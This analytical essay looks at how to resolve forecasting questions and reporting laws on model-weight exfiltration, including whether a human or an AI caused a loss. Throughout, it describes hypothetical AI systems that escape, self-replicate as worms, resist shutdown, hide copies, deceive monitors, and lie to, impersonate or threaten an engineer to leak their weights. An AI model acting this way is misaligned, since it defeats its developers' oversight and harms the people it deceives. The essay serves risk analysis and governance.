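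If a question allows only one answer, the resolver could ask who first took steps towards an outside copy. If the engineer was already planning a leak when the model offered to help, the event counts as human-caused. If the model raised the idea and argued for it until she agreed, the event counts as AI-caused, even if she believes in it completely by the end. This test gives an odd result when a model suggests a leak once, in passing, to someone who then spends six months arranging it, because the event would still count as AI-caused. Requiring sustained effort from the model would exclude that case, but the resolver would then have to judge how much effort is enough.

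### Aims that change midway

Suppose a criminal group sends an AI agent to steal model weights, and the agent gets in but sends the copy to a machine the group doesn't know about. The group's goal explains the break-in but not the destination, so a resolver should classify the event by the aim at the moment of transfer and attribute it to the AI.

The same cut-off applies in the other direction. If a researcher secretly copies a model to her own server for an experiment, and a month later the model starts resisting her attempts to stop it, the exfiltration still counts as human. The model's later resistance bears on autonomous persistence. Critics can fairly object that this leaves out the more alarming part of the case. A defender of the rule would answer that a question about exfiltration should be settled once the weights have been exfiltrated, and that persistence needs its own question.

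### Aims that nobody can establish

The most serious objection is that the model may have no definite aim. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that researchers are often unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs. Many combinations of the two could explain the same behaviour, and there may be no fact about which is right.

This matters less for a forecasting question than it seems to, because the resolver doesn't need to know whether a model left to survive, to finish its own project or to spread copies of itself. None of these is a person's goal. The resolver has to distinguish between explanations only when one of them involves a person. Exfiltration also provides more evidence than conversation does. The same paper suggests studying models that take real actions, since actions can contradict what a model says, and renting a server is a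 real action.

A developer can also put a model, unlike an employee, back in the same situation hundreds of times with one fact changed. The results still need careful interpretation. When Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate a French text about making an explosive, it translated the text. When the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had *intended* to teach the user. But the model may not have recognised what the text was until the new sentence named it. Telling a model that a copy of it is already running outside could likewise change more than that one fact, for example by making the model suspect a test.

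In some cases no one will establish whose aim the copying served, so the resolution criteria need a default. Treating unknown aims as human would miss every model that hides its purpose well, while treating them as the AI's would count every badly investigated theft as an escape. Annulling the question avoids both errors, but forecasters then get no answer in the cases where the AI's role was hardest to see.

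## Classifying by whether people kept control of the model

Under the control rule, an exfiltrated model counts as autonomous if it keeps running without depending on human direction, whether an employee, a gang or the model itself got the weights out.

How the police can respond to an exfiltrated model depends on whether anyone controls it. If a gang runs the model, they can arrest the gang, seize its machines or bargain with it. If nobody directs the model and nobody can switch it off, there is no one they can arrest or bargain with to stop it. A thief who released it on purpose may go to prison, but the model is no less dangerous than one that escaped by itself.

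The rule also avoids some of the hardest questions about evidence. The last-choice rule requires the resolver to know what an insider understood at one moment, and the aim rule requires an explanation of why the model acted. Under this rule, investigators have weeks after the event to check whether the model depends on people, for example by seeing whether it stays active while its suspected operators are in custody.

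Some forecasting questions already work roughly like this. Manifold's *When will an AI first replicate onto new hardware against user intent?* counts either a virus containing a neural network that a malicious person designed, or an AI that gets out and spreads to gain computing power or avoid shutdown. The "user" in the title is whoever uses the new hardware. Manifold's *Will AI spread through malware before 2025?* required a chain of three computers, with the AI software on each installing AI software on the next against its owner's will. It resolved No, but a Yes wouldn't have required finding out who started the chain.

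### The fine print of Metaculus 31330

A more detailed example is Metaculus' *Will an AI system self-replicate on the open internet* (question 31330), which runs until the start of 2030. It resolves Yes if credible sources report that an AI system built on a large general-purpose model has copied itself onto at least 50 devices, subject to four clauses of fine print. Manifold's *AI Warning Signs* market uses the same criteria.

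The first requires that the replication be autonomous and not rely on continued human control. A victim's click on a malicious link doesn't disqualify the event, even if the system couldn't have reached that machine without it. The system can also send data back to the person who launched it. But the event doesn't count if the system needed an intentional signal from a human operator to continue replicating after its escape or release.

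This clause is about whether the system needs direction, so a question could resolve Yes even if someone was directing it. Suppose a criminal launches a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and sends it a new list of targets every Monday. The event can count if the worm would have kept spreading without the lists, but not if it stops each week and waits for the next one.

A Yes also wouldn't show that nobody could stop the system. One worm might shut down unless its operator sends a signal every day, while another might run until its operator sends a stop signal. Both operators can end the spread whenever they like, but only the second worm could count towards a Yes.

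Under the second clause, both accidental and intentional releases count. This is the question's clearest departure from the last-choice rule, which would attribute an intentional release to the person who carried it out.

The third clause requires at least one copy to be running and to have copied itself in turn. If one machine sends the weights to 50 others but none of those copies is run, the event doesn't count. The clause also excludes an ordinary leak, however many strangers download the files, because people are doing the copying.

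The fourth clause requires at least ten of the devices to have a different owner from the rest. In the example given, a system infects 50 devices, 41 of which belong to one company. The event doesn't count because only nine devices belong to anyone else, but it would if the system infected one more device outside the company. A model that spread only to its developer's own machines wouldn't qualify, even if it reached thousands of them.

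In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that uses a language model to plan its attacks and released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines. Each run lasted seven days with no operator. On average the worm copied itself to 20.4 machines, and the longest chain of copies reached seven generations. The worm meets the first three clauses because nobody directed it after launch, the clauses allow an intentional release, and its copies made copies. It fails the other requirements because the network had fewer than 50 machines and all of them were part of the researchers' test environment.

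Anthropic's tests in October 2026 also fall short, because the model that managed the replication didn't copy itself. GLM-5.2, a very large model with publicly available weights, managed the replication sequence across all eight simulated devices in four of five trials, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. But it installed a much smaller model on each device, while GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server. Switching off that server would have removed the model managing the process. The worm that Guan and colleagues built runs its language model on machines it has taken over, so removing any one of them doesn't stop it.

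Question 31330 is both too broad and too narrow as a question about stolen or escaped weights. It is too broad because a worm like theirs, which used a model anyone can download, could spread across the internet and resolve the question Yes without any developer losing weights. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic also warned of systems that don't carry a model and instead use stolen credentials to run on commercial AI services. The criteria don't specify whether copying such a system's software, without any weights, would be enough.

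The question is too narrow because it would exclude a clear case of unaided escape, in which a model copies itself to one rented machine and pays its own rent for years without coming close to 50 devices. A question about autonomous exfiltration could reuse the first two clauses, but it should drop the device count and would need to require that the weights left without authorisation.

### Where people come into two taxonomies

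*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compares two official definitions of loss of control. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, this covers a coding agent that wiped a company's database against instructions. The stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report* excludes this case because people regained control easily.

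The paper's own taxonomy has three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" covers limited, easily contained harm, up to a limit of about $1.4 billion adapted from a US government risk assessment. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage, but people can contain it at a high cost. "Strict" loss of control is total and permanent, as in human extinction. Its review of 130 works found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of them concrete enough to estimate economic damage. Eight of those 12 were bounded and four were strict.

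These degrees depend on severity and on persistence, which is how hard the harm is to interrupt. A model running quietly on one rented machine might be very persistent but do almost no damage. The researchers used economic damage as a proxy for both, so their graph can't show such a case, and they list such scenarios as a topic for future research.

In their account, people are involved earlier, in a "state of vulnerability", when an AI system has, or could get, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control. People can create this state by giving a system too much freedom in a sensitive setting, or the AI can create it by getting around its limits. A malfunction, which can be misalignment or an ordinary fault, then triggers the loss of control. The researchers don't examine how misuse, including by insiders, might lead to either.

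This makes a thief's deliberate release hard to classify. Stix and colleagues describe misalignment as a departure from the intentions of humans, including a system's developers "and/or deployers". If a stolen model spreads as the thief intended, its behavior goes against the developer's intentions but matches those of the thief, who is now its deployer. Whether it has malfunctioned therefore depends on whose intentions count.

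Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts the safety report's definition and separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. He divides the costly cases into adversarial loss, where an AI intentionally undermines human control, and accidental loss, which has systemic causes. For example, a society might depend on AI systems so heavily that it can't collectively decide to switch them off, or many systems might interact too quickly for anyone to intervene. In Metaculus 31330, "accidental" instead describes the release, so a lab could release a model by accident and then face what Gruetzemacher calls an adversarial loss of control.

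This division is meant to guide the response. For accidental loss, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt trading when share prices crash, because the problem should stop once the systems are disconnected. For adversarial loss, he recommends escalating step by step and keeping each measure in place until the threat is gone, since the AI may adapt or hide dormant copies.

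He has no category for a model that a person let out, but his reasoning suggests how to classify one. If the model resists shutdown and hides copies of itself, responders face an adversary no matter who released it. This supports using the control rule as a guide to danger, but the AI's intentions still matter because responders need to know whether the system is working against them.

### Released on purpose, or escaped and then obedient

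Suppose a thief copies a model's weights and runs it on rented machines with enough money for a year. He tells it to survive however it can, then destroys his own passwords. Under the last-choice rule, the event is human-caused because he knew what he was doing. It is also human-caused under the aim rule, since even the model's goal of surviving came from him. Under the control rule, the model is autonomous because he gave up control of it.

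Suppose a model escapes entirely on its own. A month later, fraudsters find it, take over its accounts and start giving it work, and the model obeys. This is an AI escape under the last-choice and aim rules, but it isn't autonomous under the control rule because people are directing the model.

Letting a new owner change the answer has a parallel in wildlife law. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design about AI agents that outlive their owners, compares such agents to feral animals. In wildlife law, a wild animal belongs to nobody until someone captures it, and then it becomes that person's property. The gang has, in effect, captured the model. But lawmakers have also made it a crime to abandon domestic animals, so they evidently thought it mattered how an animal got loose as well as whether it has an owner now.

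The second case is a serious problem for anyone using the control rule to forecast escapes. The gang's arrival a month later doesn't change what the escape revealed about the model and its other copies. Yet the same exfiltration counts as autonomous if the resolver checks after two weeks, but not after six.

A fixed observation period would remove the inconsistency, but someone has to choose its length. Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short phase in which a highly capable system has become independent but hasn't yet set up backup infrastructure. A question that covers only this phase would include models that people might still stop quickly. One that requires six months of independence would exclude those, along with any model that a gang captured in the meantime. Requiring six months measures lasting danger better, though the shorter phase is closer to what people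 usually mean by an escape.

The case of the thief is difficult for a different reason: a Yes would show that the model could survive outside the developer's systems, but not that it would ever have tried to leave. The probability of a Yes would depend partly on how many people are willing to release a model on purpose, which has little to do with alignment. This might not matter to an emergency planner, but it would matter to a researcher estimating how often models turn against their developers.

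### Orders, an off switch or the bills

Classifying cases by whether people kept control requires a definition of control, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) says that work on the subject often lacks one. In the military, control can mean a commander's authority over subordinates, while in engineering it means getting a desired output by adjusting an input. The paper defines it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that it is always relative to who has it and at what level. For example, if a gang tells a stolen model to make money and leaves everything else to it, the gang controls the goal but not the tasks, and the developer controls neither.

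For an exfiltrated model, the plausible meanings are giving it orders, being able to stop it and paying its bills.

**Giving orders.** On this reading, people control a model if it does what they tell it to. This is hard to apply when nobody is giving it orders. Hu and Fangting imagine an agent that earns money for its owner and carries on after he dies. If he hadn't given it an order in the year before his death, the number of orders it received didn't change when he died, but he could no longer give one. A question based on orders therefore has to specify whether someone must be giving them, or whether it is enough that the model would obey if given one.

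**Being able to stop it.** Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give this an exact form. Let H = 0 mean that a human asks the system to shut down, and S = 0 mean that the system and any agents it has created have shut down. The system is obedient if

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.

The "do" means that we imagine the human requesting a shutdown, whether or not they ever would. The paper also describes a weaker condition, which requires only that any shutdown the human actually requests succeeds. Any system meets this condition if nobody asks, so a thief who has never tested his off switch would count as being in control even if the switch doesn't work.

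In their account, obedience alone isn't enough for safety, because a system could manipulate the human into never asking it to shut down. They also distinguish obedience from shutting down unasked whenever that would be better for the human, which a system could do while ignoring instructions. Their full standard holds only for a particular human and interaction, so an escaped model that shuts down for its new owner might refuse its developer.

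Classification also depends on who counts as able to stop the model. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe four levels of independence in *Self-Sovereign Agent*. A Level 1 agent relies on a sponsor for everything. A Level 2 agent covers its own costs but depends on a particular host or account, so shutting that down can disable it however much money it has. A Level 3 agent starts new copies faster than others can remove them. A Level 4 agent can also change its own methods when conditions change. Once deployed, it can continue without its developer's direction, which the researchers call "launch-and-detach".

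The model that escapes unaided to one rented machine is at Level 2. The cloud company could shut the model down with one command but doesn't know the model is there. Counting the company as being in control would mean that even an AI escape with no human help isn't autonomous, so it is more sensible to count only people who know about the model and can shut down every copy.

Qu and colleagues call an agent self-funding if its expected revenue at least equals its operating costs, including computing, tools, transaction fees and failed attempts. If these costs total $100 a week, an agent that expects to earn $120 can support itself, while one that expects $80 needs someone to supply the other $20. If all copies of an agent share a wallet with their developer, the developer can cut off their funding by withdrawing the money, without giving them an order. The developer loses this power if each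 copy has its own wallet.

Paying for a model doesn't always give someone control over it. In the scenario Hu and Fangting describe, an agent that runs out of money freezes, and any stranger can revive it decades later by adding money to its wallet. The stranger may have no further say in what it does, and the same could be true of volunteers who host an escaped model. A worm's victims pay for its electricity and hardware without knowing it.

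The table shows how the readings come apart, taking each one as the whole test.

| Case | Orders | Ability to stop | Bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief releases a model and gives it no more orders, but keeps a working off switch and pays for its servers | Autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| An escaped model obeys a gang that can switch it off, and earns its own running costs | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Autonomous |
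| A worm on victims' machines attacks the targets its maker chooses, but nobody can recall it | Not autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| An agent supports itself and gets no orders, but its owner can shut it down | Autonomous | Not autonomous | Autonomous |

Any two of the readings differ on at least two of the four cases. Metaculus 31330 uses a test that doesn't exactly match any of them, which is whether the system needs a signal from an operator. The worm in the third row could count under that test if it would keep spreading without its maker's choices. It's unclear whether the thief's monthly payment in the first row is an "intentional signal".

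Defining control as the ability to stop the model best fits the argument for the control rule. A worm that no one can stop is dangerous even if it takes its maker's suggestions, while an agent with a reliable off switch is much less dangerous, no matter who pays for it. But people often learn whether an off switch works only by trying it, so a resolver may have to wait for a failed attempt or rely on technical evidence that no one could have shut down all the copies.

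## Counting every loss and recording human and AI roles separately

Under the separate-record rule, any unauthorised loss of model weights counts, and the resolver records what people and AI systems did as separate facts. The rule is based on the view that a single verdict on whether people or AI were responsible is a mistake, so the resolver doesn't have to decide which fact matters most. For example, if a model tricks an engineer into taking the weights home, the resolver records the loss, that the aim came from the model and that the engineer made the copy.

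A question writer can apply this view by asking only whether weights got out, by adding "mixed" as a possible answer alongside "human" and "AI", or by recording who carried out each step.

### Why safety engineers distrust single causes

Traditional hazard analysis works well when an accident traces back to a broken part, such as a stuck valve. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) argue in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that it often fails for systems containing AI, because these systems can cause harm even when every part works as intended. They use STAMP, which models an accident as a failure somewhere in the loop through which a controller keeps a process within set limits. STPA, the hazard analysis method based on STAMP, has four steps.

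1. List the losses to prevent, and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what controls each process and what feedback they get.
3. Look for unsafe control actions. A necessary action may never come, an unnecessary one may come anyway, or an action may come at the wrong time or last for the wrong length of time.
4. Trace the scenarios that would explain each unsafe action.

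Suppose a developer lets an AI agent back up project folders to outside storage, and a security officer can stop any transfer. One night the agent backs up a folder that happens to contain model weights. The monitoring software raises an alert after ten minutes, as its designers intended. The officer tries to stop the transfer five minutes later, which is as fast as anyone expects of her, but the transfer took only twelve minutes and has already finished. In STPA's terms, the control action came too late. Barrett and colleagues expect timing to be a particular problem because AI systems can act much faster than the people controlling them.

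Asking whether a human or an AI caused this loss is of little use to a resolver, because the agent made the transfer, a person had given it permission, and the alert was too slow for the network's speed. Barrett and colleagues stress that most loss scenarios involve several components. Their tables give each scenario its own row, with separate columns for the hazard, the control action that went wrong, and the AI characteristics that contributed. A record of an exfiltration could use a similar layout.

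The paper supports the rule less strongly when someone wants the weights to get out. It leaves out both malevolent humans and controllers in which a human and an AI share the job, so it doesn't analyse a persuaded insider or a gang with AI agents. It is also written for engineers trying to prevent the next accident, who should fix every weak point, whoever was behind the last one, but a forecaster estimating how often models try to escape needs to know whether a model meant to. The engineering argument therefore supports recording several causes, but it doesn't justify leaving causes out of the record.

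### Asking only whether weights got out

An outcome-only question has no condition about who or what was responsible. Two Metaculus questions and one Manifold question come close to this, though their wording covers different cases.

Metaculus question 30333, *Will the model weights of any AI system developed by a frontier lab be "stolen or leaked" before 2030*, has the plainest wording. "Stolen or leaked" doesn't require a particular kind of thief, or any thief at all, so it covers an angry employee, an engineer persuaded by a model, a gang's AI agents and a careless upload. A model that escapes without human help is harder to classify. It has arguably stolen its weights from its developer, but some readers would object that a thing can't steal itself. If volunteers then share copies of the escaped model, "leaked" becomes a better fit.

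Metaculus question 15562 asks whether the estimated training FLOPs of any exfiltrated AI will exceed an indicated amount. FLOPs are the arithmetic operations used to train a model, a rough guide to its scale. "Exfiltrated" can describe a model that people took or one that took itself, so the question covers the persuaded-insider, human-started and volunteer-host cases if the model is large enough. It is less clear whether the word covers an employee publishing the files by mistake, since it usually describes something deliberate.

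Leaving out agency removes one source of dispute, but the question's training compute thresholds are still ambiguous. They rise from "10e26" for 2026 to "10e32" for 2036 and 2040. In standard notation 10e26 means 10 × 10²⁶, or 10²⁷, but people often write it when they mean 10²⁶. A stolen model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations would pass the 2026 threshold if it is 10²⁶ but not if it is 10²⁷.

A Manifold question asks whether a major AI lab will announce by the end of 2026 that hackers stole the weights of one of its systems. It resolves Yes if Meta AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses that it suffered a cyberattack and believes that someone stole the weights of at least one proprietary model. The attacker could be anyone, but the method has to be a cyberattack. A break-in by a gang's AI agents would qualify. An engineer copying files she already has access to probably wouldn't,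 whether she acted alone or a model persuaded her. A model copying out its own weights would count only if the lab described the model's behaviour as a cyberattack and the weights as stolen.

The lab also has to make the loss public. In May 2026 the market stood at 41%, but one trader put the chance at about 25%, partly because companies have good reason to keep quiet about breaches. Another estimated 18% and noted that Anthropic had recently disclosed unauthorised access to a model but said that nobody had taken its weights. If there were a 40% chance of a qualifying theft and a 50% chance that the lab would then announce it in time, the right price would be 20%. Someone who read that price as the chance of a theft would underestimate it by half.

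| Case | "Stolen or leaked" | "Exfiltrated AI", if large enough | Lab discloses a cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee leak | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Persuaded insider | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Human-started | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unaided escape | Unclear | Yes | Only if the lab calls it an attack |
| Volunteer host | Likely if hosts share copies | Yes | Only if the lab calls the escape an attack |

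An outcome-only question is enough for some purposes. A government worried that a rival state will run a stolen model needs to know how likely the loss is and how capable the model would be. The resolver can also settle the question as soon as someone confirms the loss, without waiting for an investigation into motives. But a researcher who wants to know whether models are becoming more inclined to escape would learn little from the forecast, because human theft could account for most of the probability.

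### How three legal texts divide theft, escape and loss of control

Lawmakers face a similar choice when they decide which incidents a developer must report. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of California's law in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Weight exfiltration and loss of control have separate clauses, and both require death or injury. The weights clause also covers unauthorised access and modification. It doesn't specify who was responsible, so theft by a person and escape by a model fall under the same clause.

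A third clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The clause applies even if no one is hurt, so the law can treat an escape more strictly than a theft. If an employee sells the weights and nobody is harmed, the weights clause doesn't apply, but if a model gets the same weights out by deceiving its developer's monitors, the developer may have to report it within 15 days of discovering it.

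The persuaded insider is a borderline case because the clause covers deception "against the frontier developer" and the model deceived one employee. Lying to her looks much like lying to the company if she was responsible for guarding the weights, but less so if she worked on something unrelated.

The remaining clause covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means serious injury or death for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. An incident can qualify if a model, without meaningful human oversight, does something that would be theft if a human did it. Property can be intangible, so an AI that takes weights worth more than $1 billion might meet this test even if nobody is hurt. The developer could argue that it still has the original weights and so hasn't lost any property. A fall in its own share price wouldn't count as the loss,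 because the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill lists lost equity value as an exclusion.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies these four categories almost word for word. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. The law firm Alston & Bird described an earlier version of the act that had separate triggers for a model acting without a user's request and for an unauthorised disclosure of weights. Either could count if it raised the risk of critical harm, even if no harm had occurred yet. That version would have been more useful to forecasters because it distinguished an AI acting on its own from a leak and didn't depend on injuries.

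The final act keeps reporting separate from blame. A developer must report an incident whoever caused it, but can still argue that another "person, entity, or factor" was responsible for the harm, and "factor" is broad enough to include an AI.

Both states' reporting forms have fields for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement and whether the incident involved internal use of a model, but not for who moved the weights. Both states also exempt these reports from public-records law and will publish only anonymised, aggregated information, so a forecasting question that relied on the reports might never resolve.

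The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which providers of general-purpose AI models can choose to sign, comes closest to the separate-record rule. It defines "(self-)exfiltration" as access to weights or associated assets, or their transfer from secure storage, "by the model itself and/or an unauthorised actor". This puts theft, escape and joint efforts into one category. No one has to be hurt, and unauthorised access counts even if the weights never leave secure storage. The Code's definition of insider threats is just as broad, covering disgruntled employees, spies, models that exfiltrate themselves and accidental leaks.

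Read literally, the definition doesn't cover an engineer who is authorised to work with the weights and takes them home, because she isn't an "unauthorised actor". The code counts employees among insider threats, which suggests that the definition is meant to cover her. California's wording avoids the problem by applying "unauthorized" to the act instead of the person.

Elsewhere, the code lists loss of control as a systemic risk, with self-replication and deception among its possible sources. A model that copies itself out and keeps running could therefore fall under both exfiltration and loss of control, while a theft by people who keep the model under control would fall under exfiltration alone.

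| | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft and escape | Merged, but deception by the model has its own clause | Same as California | Merged, with joint efforts included |
| Loss of control | Separate incident | Separate incident | Separate risk, which can overlap |
| Injury needed for a loss of weights to count | Yes | Yes | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting it | 15 days | 72 hours | 5 days |
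| Information about causes | Short statement | Short statement | Chain of events, the model's involvement and root causes |

Under the code, a developer's initial report must describe the chain of events and the model's involvement. The root cause analysis can wait until the final report, due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The analysis must cover the model's outputs, the inputs that contributed to them and any safeguards that failed. An investigator could fill in most of the seven steps from such a report, but it might omit whose aim the copying served, since the code doesn't directly require that.

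### Adding a mixed answer

A question with the answers "human", "AI", "mixed" and "no loss" is more informative than one about the outcome alone, and its "mixed" answer covers joint operations. Counting joint operations as Yes, as *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights from a frontier developer* does, works when a question is about only one kind of culprit. If separate questions about humans and AI both did this, joint operations would count twice, and the two probabilities could add up to more than the chance of any loss.

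If any contribution counts, the "mixed" category could cover almost every event. An employee who leaks weights out of spite might ask a chatbot to edit his farewell message. A criminal group will probably use AI tools somewhere in a break-in, just as it uses email. Conversely, a model that escapes without help can do so partly because people trained it, gave it tools and configured its server badly. Classifying all these events as mixed would give forecasters no more information than a question about the outcome alone.

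A defender can reply that "mixed" needs a threshold, such as requiring that at least one person and at least one AI each made a choice aimed at getting the weights out, and that the copy depended on both choices. The spiteful employee's leak would then count as human, because the chatbot's help with his message had nothing to do with moving the weights. An escape through the badly configured server wouldn't count as mixed, because nobody configured the server in order to let the model out. The case of the persuaded insider would count as mixed, because the model worked to get a copy outside and the engineer chose to make one.

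The threshold also separates two versions of the human-started case. If a gang names the weights it wants and its agents carry out the plan, the event is human. If the gang asks for whatever is valuable and the agents select the weights, the event is mixed because the agents made a choice of their own. Some people will find this too lenient on the gang, since it would have welcomed the weights in either case.

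Even with a threshold, mixed events may be the most common kind, and forcing them into "human" or "AI" would hide that. Finding that most events are mixed would also suggest that the mixed category needs dividing, because an AI recruiting a person is a very different cause for alarm from a person recruiting an AI.

Resolvers could also use "mixed" too rarely. In the AI Incident Database, where the classifier has to choose a main cause, fewer than 1% of incidents were classified as "Other". "Mixed" could become just as rare if resolvers treat it as a last resort. Cases where the cause is unknown need a separate answer, because counting them as "mixed" would make a badly investigated theft look like cooperation between a person and an AI.

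### Putting a number on each share

Another way to divide up mixed events is to score how responsible each party was. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a formula for this. A party's degree of responsibility for an outcome is

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the party's act became decisive. An act is decisive if the outcome would not have happened without it. A party that didn't contribute to causing the outcome scores 0.

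Their best-known example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters is decisive, so k = 0 and each scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one supporter became decisive, so k = 5 and each scores 1/6.

Suppose a developer's weights can leave only if a human reviewer and an AI reviewer both approve the transfer, and both wrongly approve it. If either had refused, the weights would have stayed, so k = 0 for each reviewer.

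- Human reviewer: 1/(0 + 1) = 1
- AI reviewer: 1/(0 + 1) = 1

Next, suppose the developer requires approval from only one of the two reviewers, and again both approve. The human's approval isn't decisive, because the AI's approval alone would have let the weights out. It would be decisive if the AI had refused, which is one change, so k = 1 for the human. By the same reasoning, k = 1 for the AI.

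- Human reviewer: 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2
- AI reviewer: 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2

Calling an event AI-caused if the AI's score is more than half can fail to separate AI-caused losses from human-caused ones. When both approvals are necessary, the AI and the human each score 1, so a question about AI-caused losses and a matching question about human-caused losses would both resolve Yes. When either approval is enough, neither party scores more than half, so both questions would resolve No even though the weights were exfiltrated.

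The test fails because these scores add up to 2 in one example and 1 in the other, so they aren't shares of a whole. Dividing each score by the total doesn't help, since each party then gets exactly half in both examples and neither passes. Changing the test to "at least half" makes both parties pass in both examples.

Most mixed exfiltrations resemble the example in which both approvals are necessary. In the persuaded-insider case, the weights would have stayed if the model hadn't lied or if the engineer had refused, so each scores 1. The score doesn't reflect the fact that the model deceived the engineer. Chockler and Halpern account for knowledge with a separate measure, the degree of blame, which averages a party's responsibility over the situations it thought possible when it acted. If the engineer thought there was a 10% chance that an archive contained the weights, and that in that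 case the exfiltration depended entirely on her, her degree of blame for sending it would be 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. That result is sensible, but a resolver would have to know what probabilities she had in mind.

The scores also depend on how the resolver counts AI systems. Suppose one human and four AI agents approve a transfer, and any single approval is enough. The human's approval would be decisive only if all four agents refused, so the human scores 1/5, as does each agent. If the agents are copies of the same model and the resolver counts them as one AI, the human scores 1/2 for the same conduct.

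The formula is more useful to the developer. Scores of 1 mean that replacing one bad reviewer would have prevented the exfiltration, and scores of 1/2 mean that it wouldn't have. But a resolver can't use the scores to decide which party to name.

### Recording who filled each step

The fullest version of the rule records who carried out each of the seven steps, from forming the aim to keeping the model running. If each entry can be "person", "AI", "both" or "unknown", there are 4⁷ = 16,384 possible records, far too many to forecast. A question writer can instead ask separate questions about a few important entries.

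Well-chosen entries would let people who favour different rules use the same record. One entry could state whether any person knowingly approved moving the weights outside, which is most of the information needed to apply the last-choice rule. Another could state where the aim came from, and a third whether the model now depends on human direction. A security analyst, an alignment researcher and an emergency planner could then each look up the fact they care about without having to accept another's definition of an AI escape.

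Suppose a developer has a 20% chance of losing its weights over some period. If a loss happens, there is a 50% chance that AI agents carried out the transfer and a 10% chance that an AI formed the aim of taking them. The chance of a loss in which agents carried out the transfer is then 0.20 × 0.50 = 10%, and the chance of a loss in which an AI formed the aim is 0.20 × 0.10 = 2%.

The question writer should ask for these combined probabilities directly, as in "Will weights leave in an incident where an AI formed the aim?" This question resolves No if no weights leave. A conditional question would instead ask about the AI's role *if* a loss happens, and the resolver would annul it if none does. With a 20% chance of a loss, the resolver would annul it four times out of five, and forecasters would rarely learn how well they had done.

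Recording each step separately also means that missing evidence about one step need not annul the rest. Server logs might show that an AI agent transferred the files, while nobody can establish who gave it the order. The resolver can then settle the question about the transfer and annul only the one about the aim. With a single verdict, the resolver could have to guess or annul everything.

Recording the roles separately won't settle every dispute. People who disagree about whether a persuaded engineer chose freely will also disagree about whether to write "person" or "both" beside the decision to act. But that disagreement affects only one entry, and the others still resolve. A resolver can also write down what happened, such as "the model told her that management would delete it, and she copied the files", and let readers decide what to call it.

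A practical drawback of asking several questions is that each one needs enough forecasters. In late 2024, the Metaculus question on stolen or leaked weights had only six forecasters. Splitting a small group across four or five questions could make each forecast unreliable, and many readers will look only at the headline figure anyway. A question writer who expects little interest would do better to ask one question about the loss and one about the AI's aim than to ask about all seven steps.

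## Does a persuaded or deceived insider still count as the human cause?

Suppose an engineer sends a model's weights to an outside machine because the model has spent a month arguing that she should. She knows what she is sending, where it is going and that her employer forbids it. Under the last-choice rule, the event is human-caused because she could have refused. Under the aim rule, it is AI-caused if the model was trying to get its weights copied to an outside machine and she had no plan to send them before the model raised the idea.

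The two sides can agree about how much to blame the engineer. Someone who favours the aim rule can think she deserves to lose her job and still count the loss as an AI escape. The two sides disagree about whether her informed agreement makes this a different kind of event from the model exploiting a security flaw. Supporters of the last-choice rule think it does, because she could have refused. Supporters of the aim rule see an engineer who gives in as another weakness that the model exploited.

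How much the rules differ depends on how the model influenced her. If it was trying to bring about a copy all along, the aim rule attributes every case in the table to the AI, but some kinds of influence are much better evidence of that aim than others.

| Influence | Example | Last-choice rule | Evidence of the model's aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| True argument | The model shows her real plans to delete it and argues against them | Human | Weak |
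| False statement | It tells her that the files are test logs | AI | Moderate, since models also make mistakes |
| Impersonation | It writes to her as her manager and orders the transfer | AI, if she thinks the transfer is authorised | Strong |
| Threat | It will reveal her affair unless she copies the files | AI, if the threat is serious enough | Strong |
| Emotional attachment | She has grown fond of the model and wants to save it | Human | Weak, unless the model cultivated the attachment |

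### True arguments

*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The last-choice rule makes roughly the same distinction, treating the decision as the engineer's if the model gives her only true reasons.

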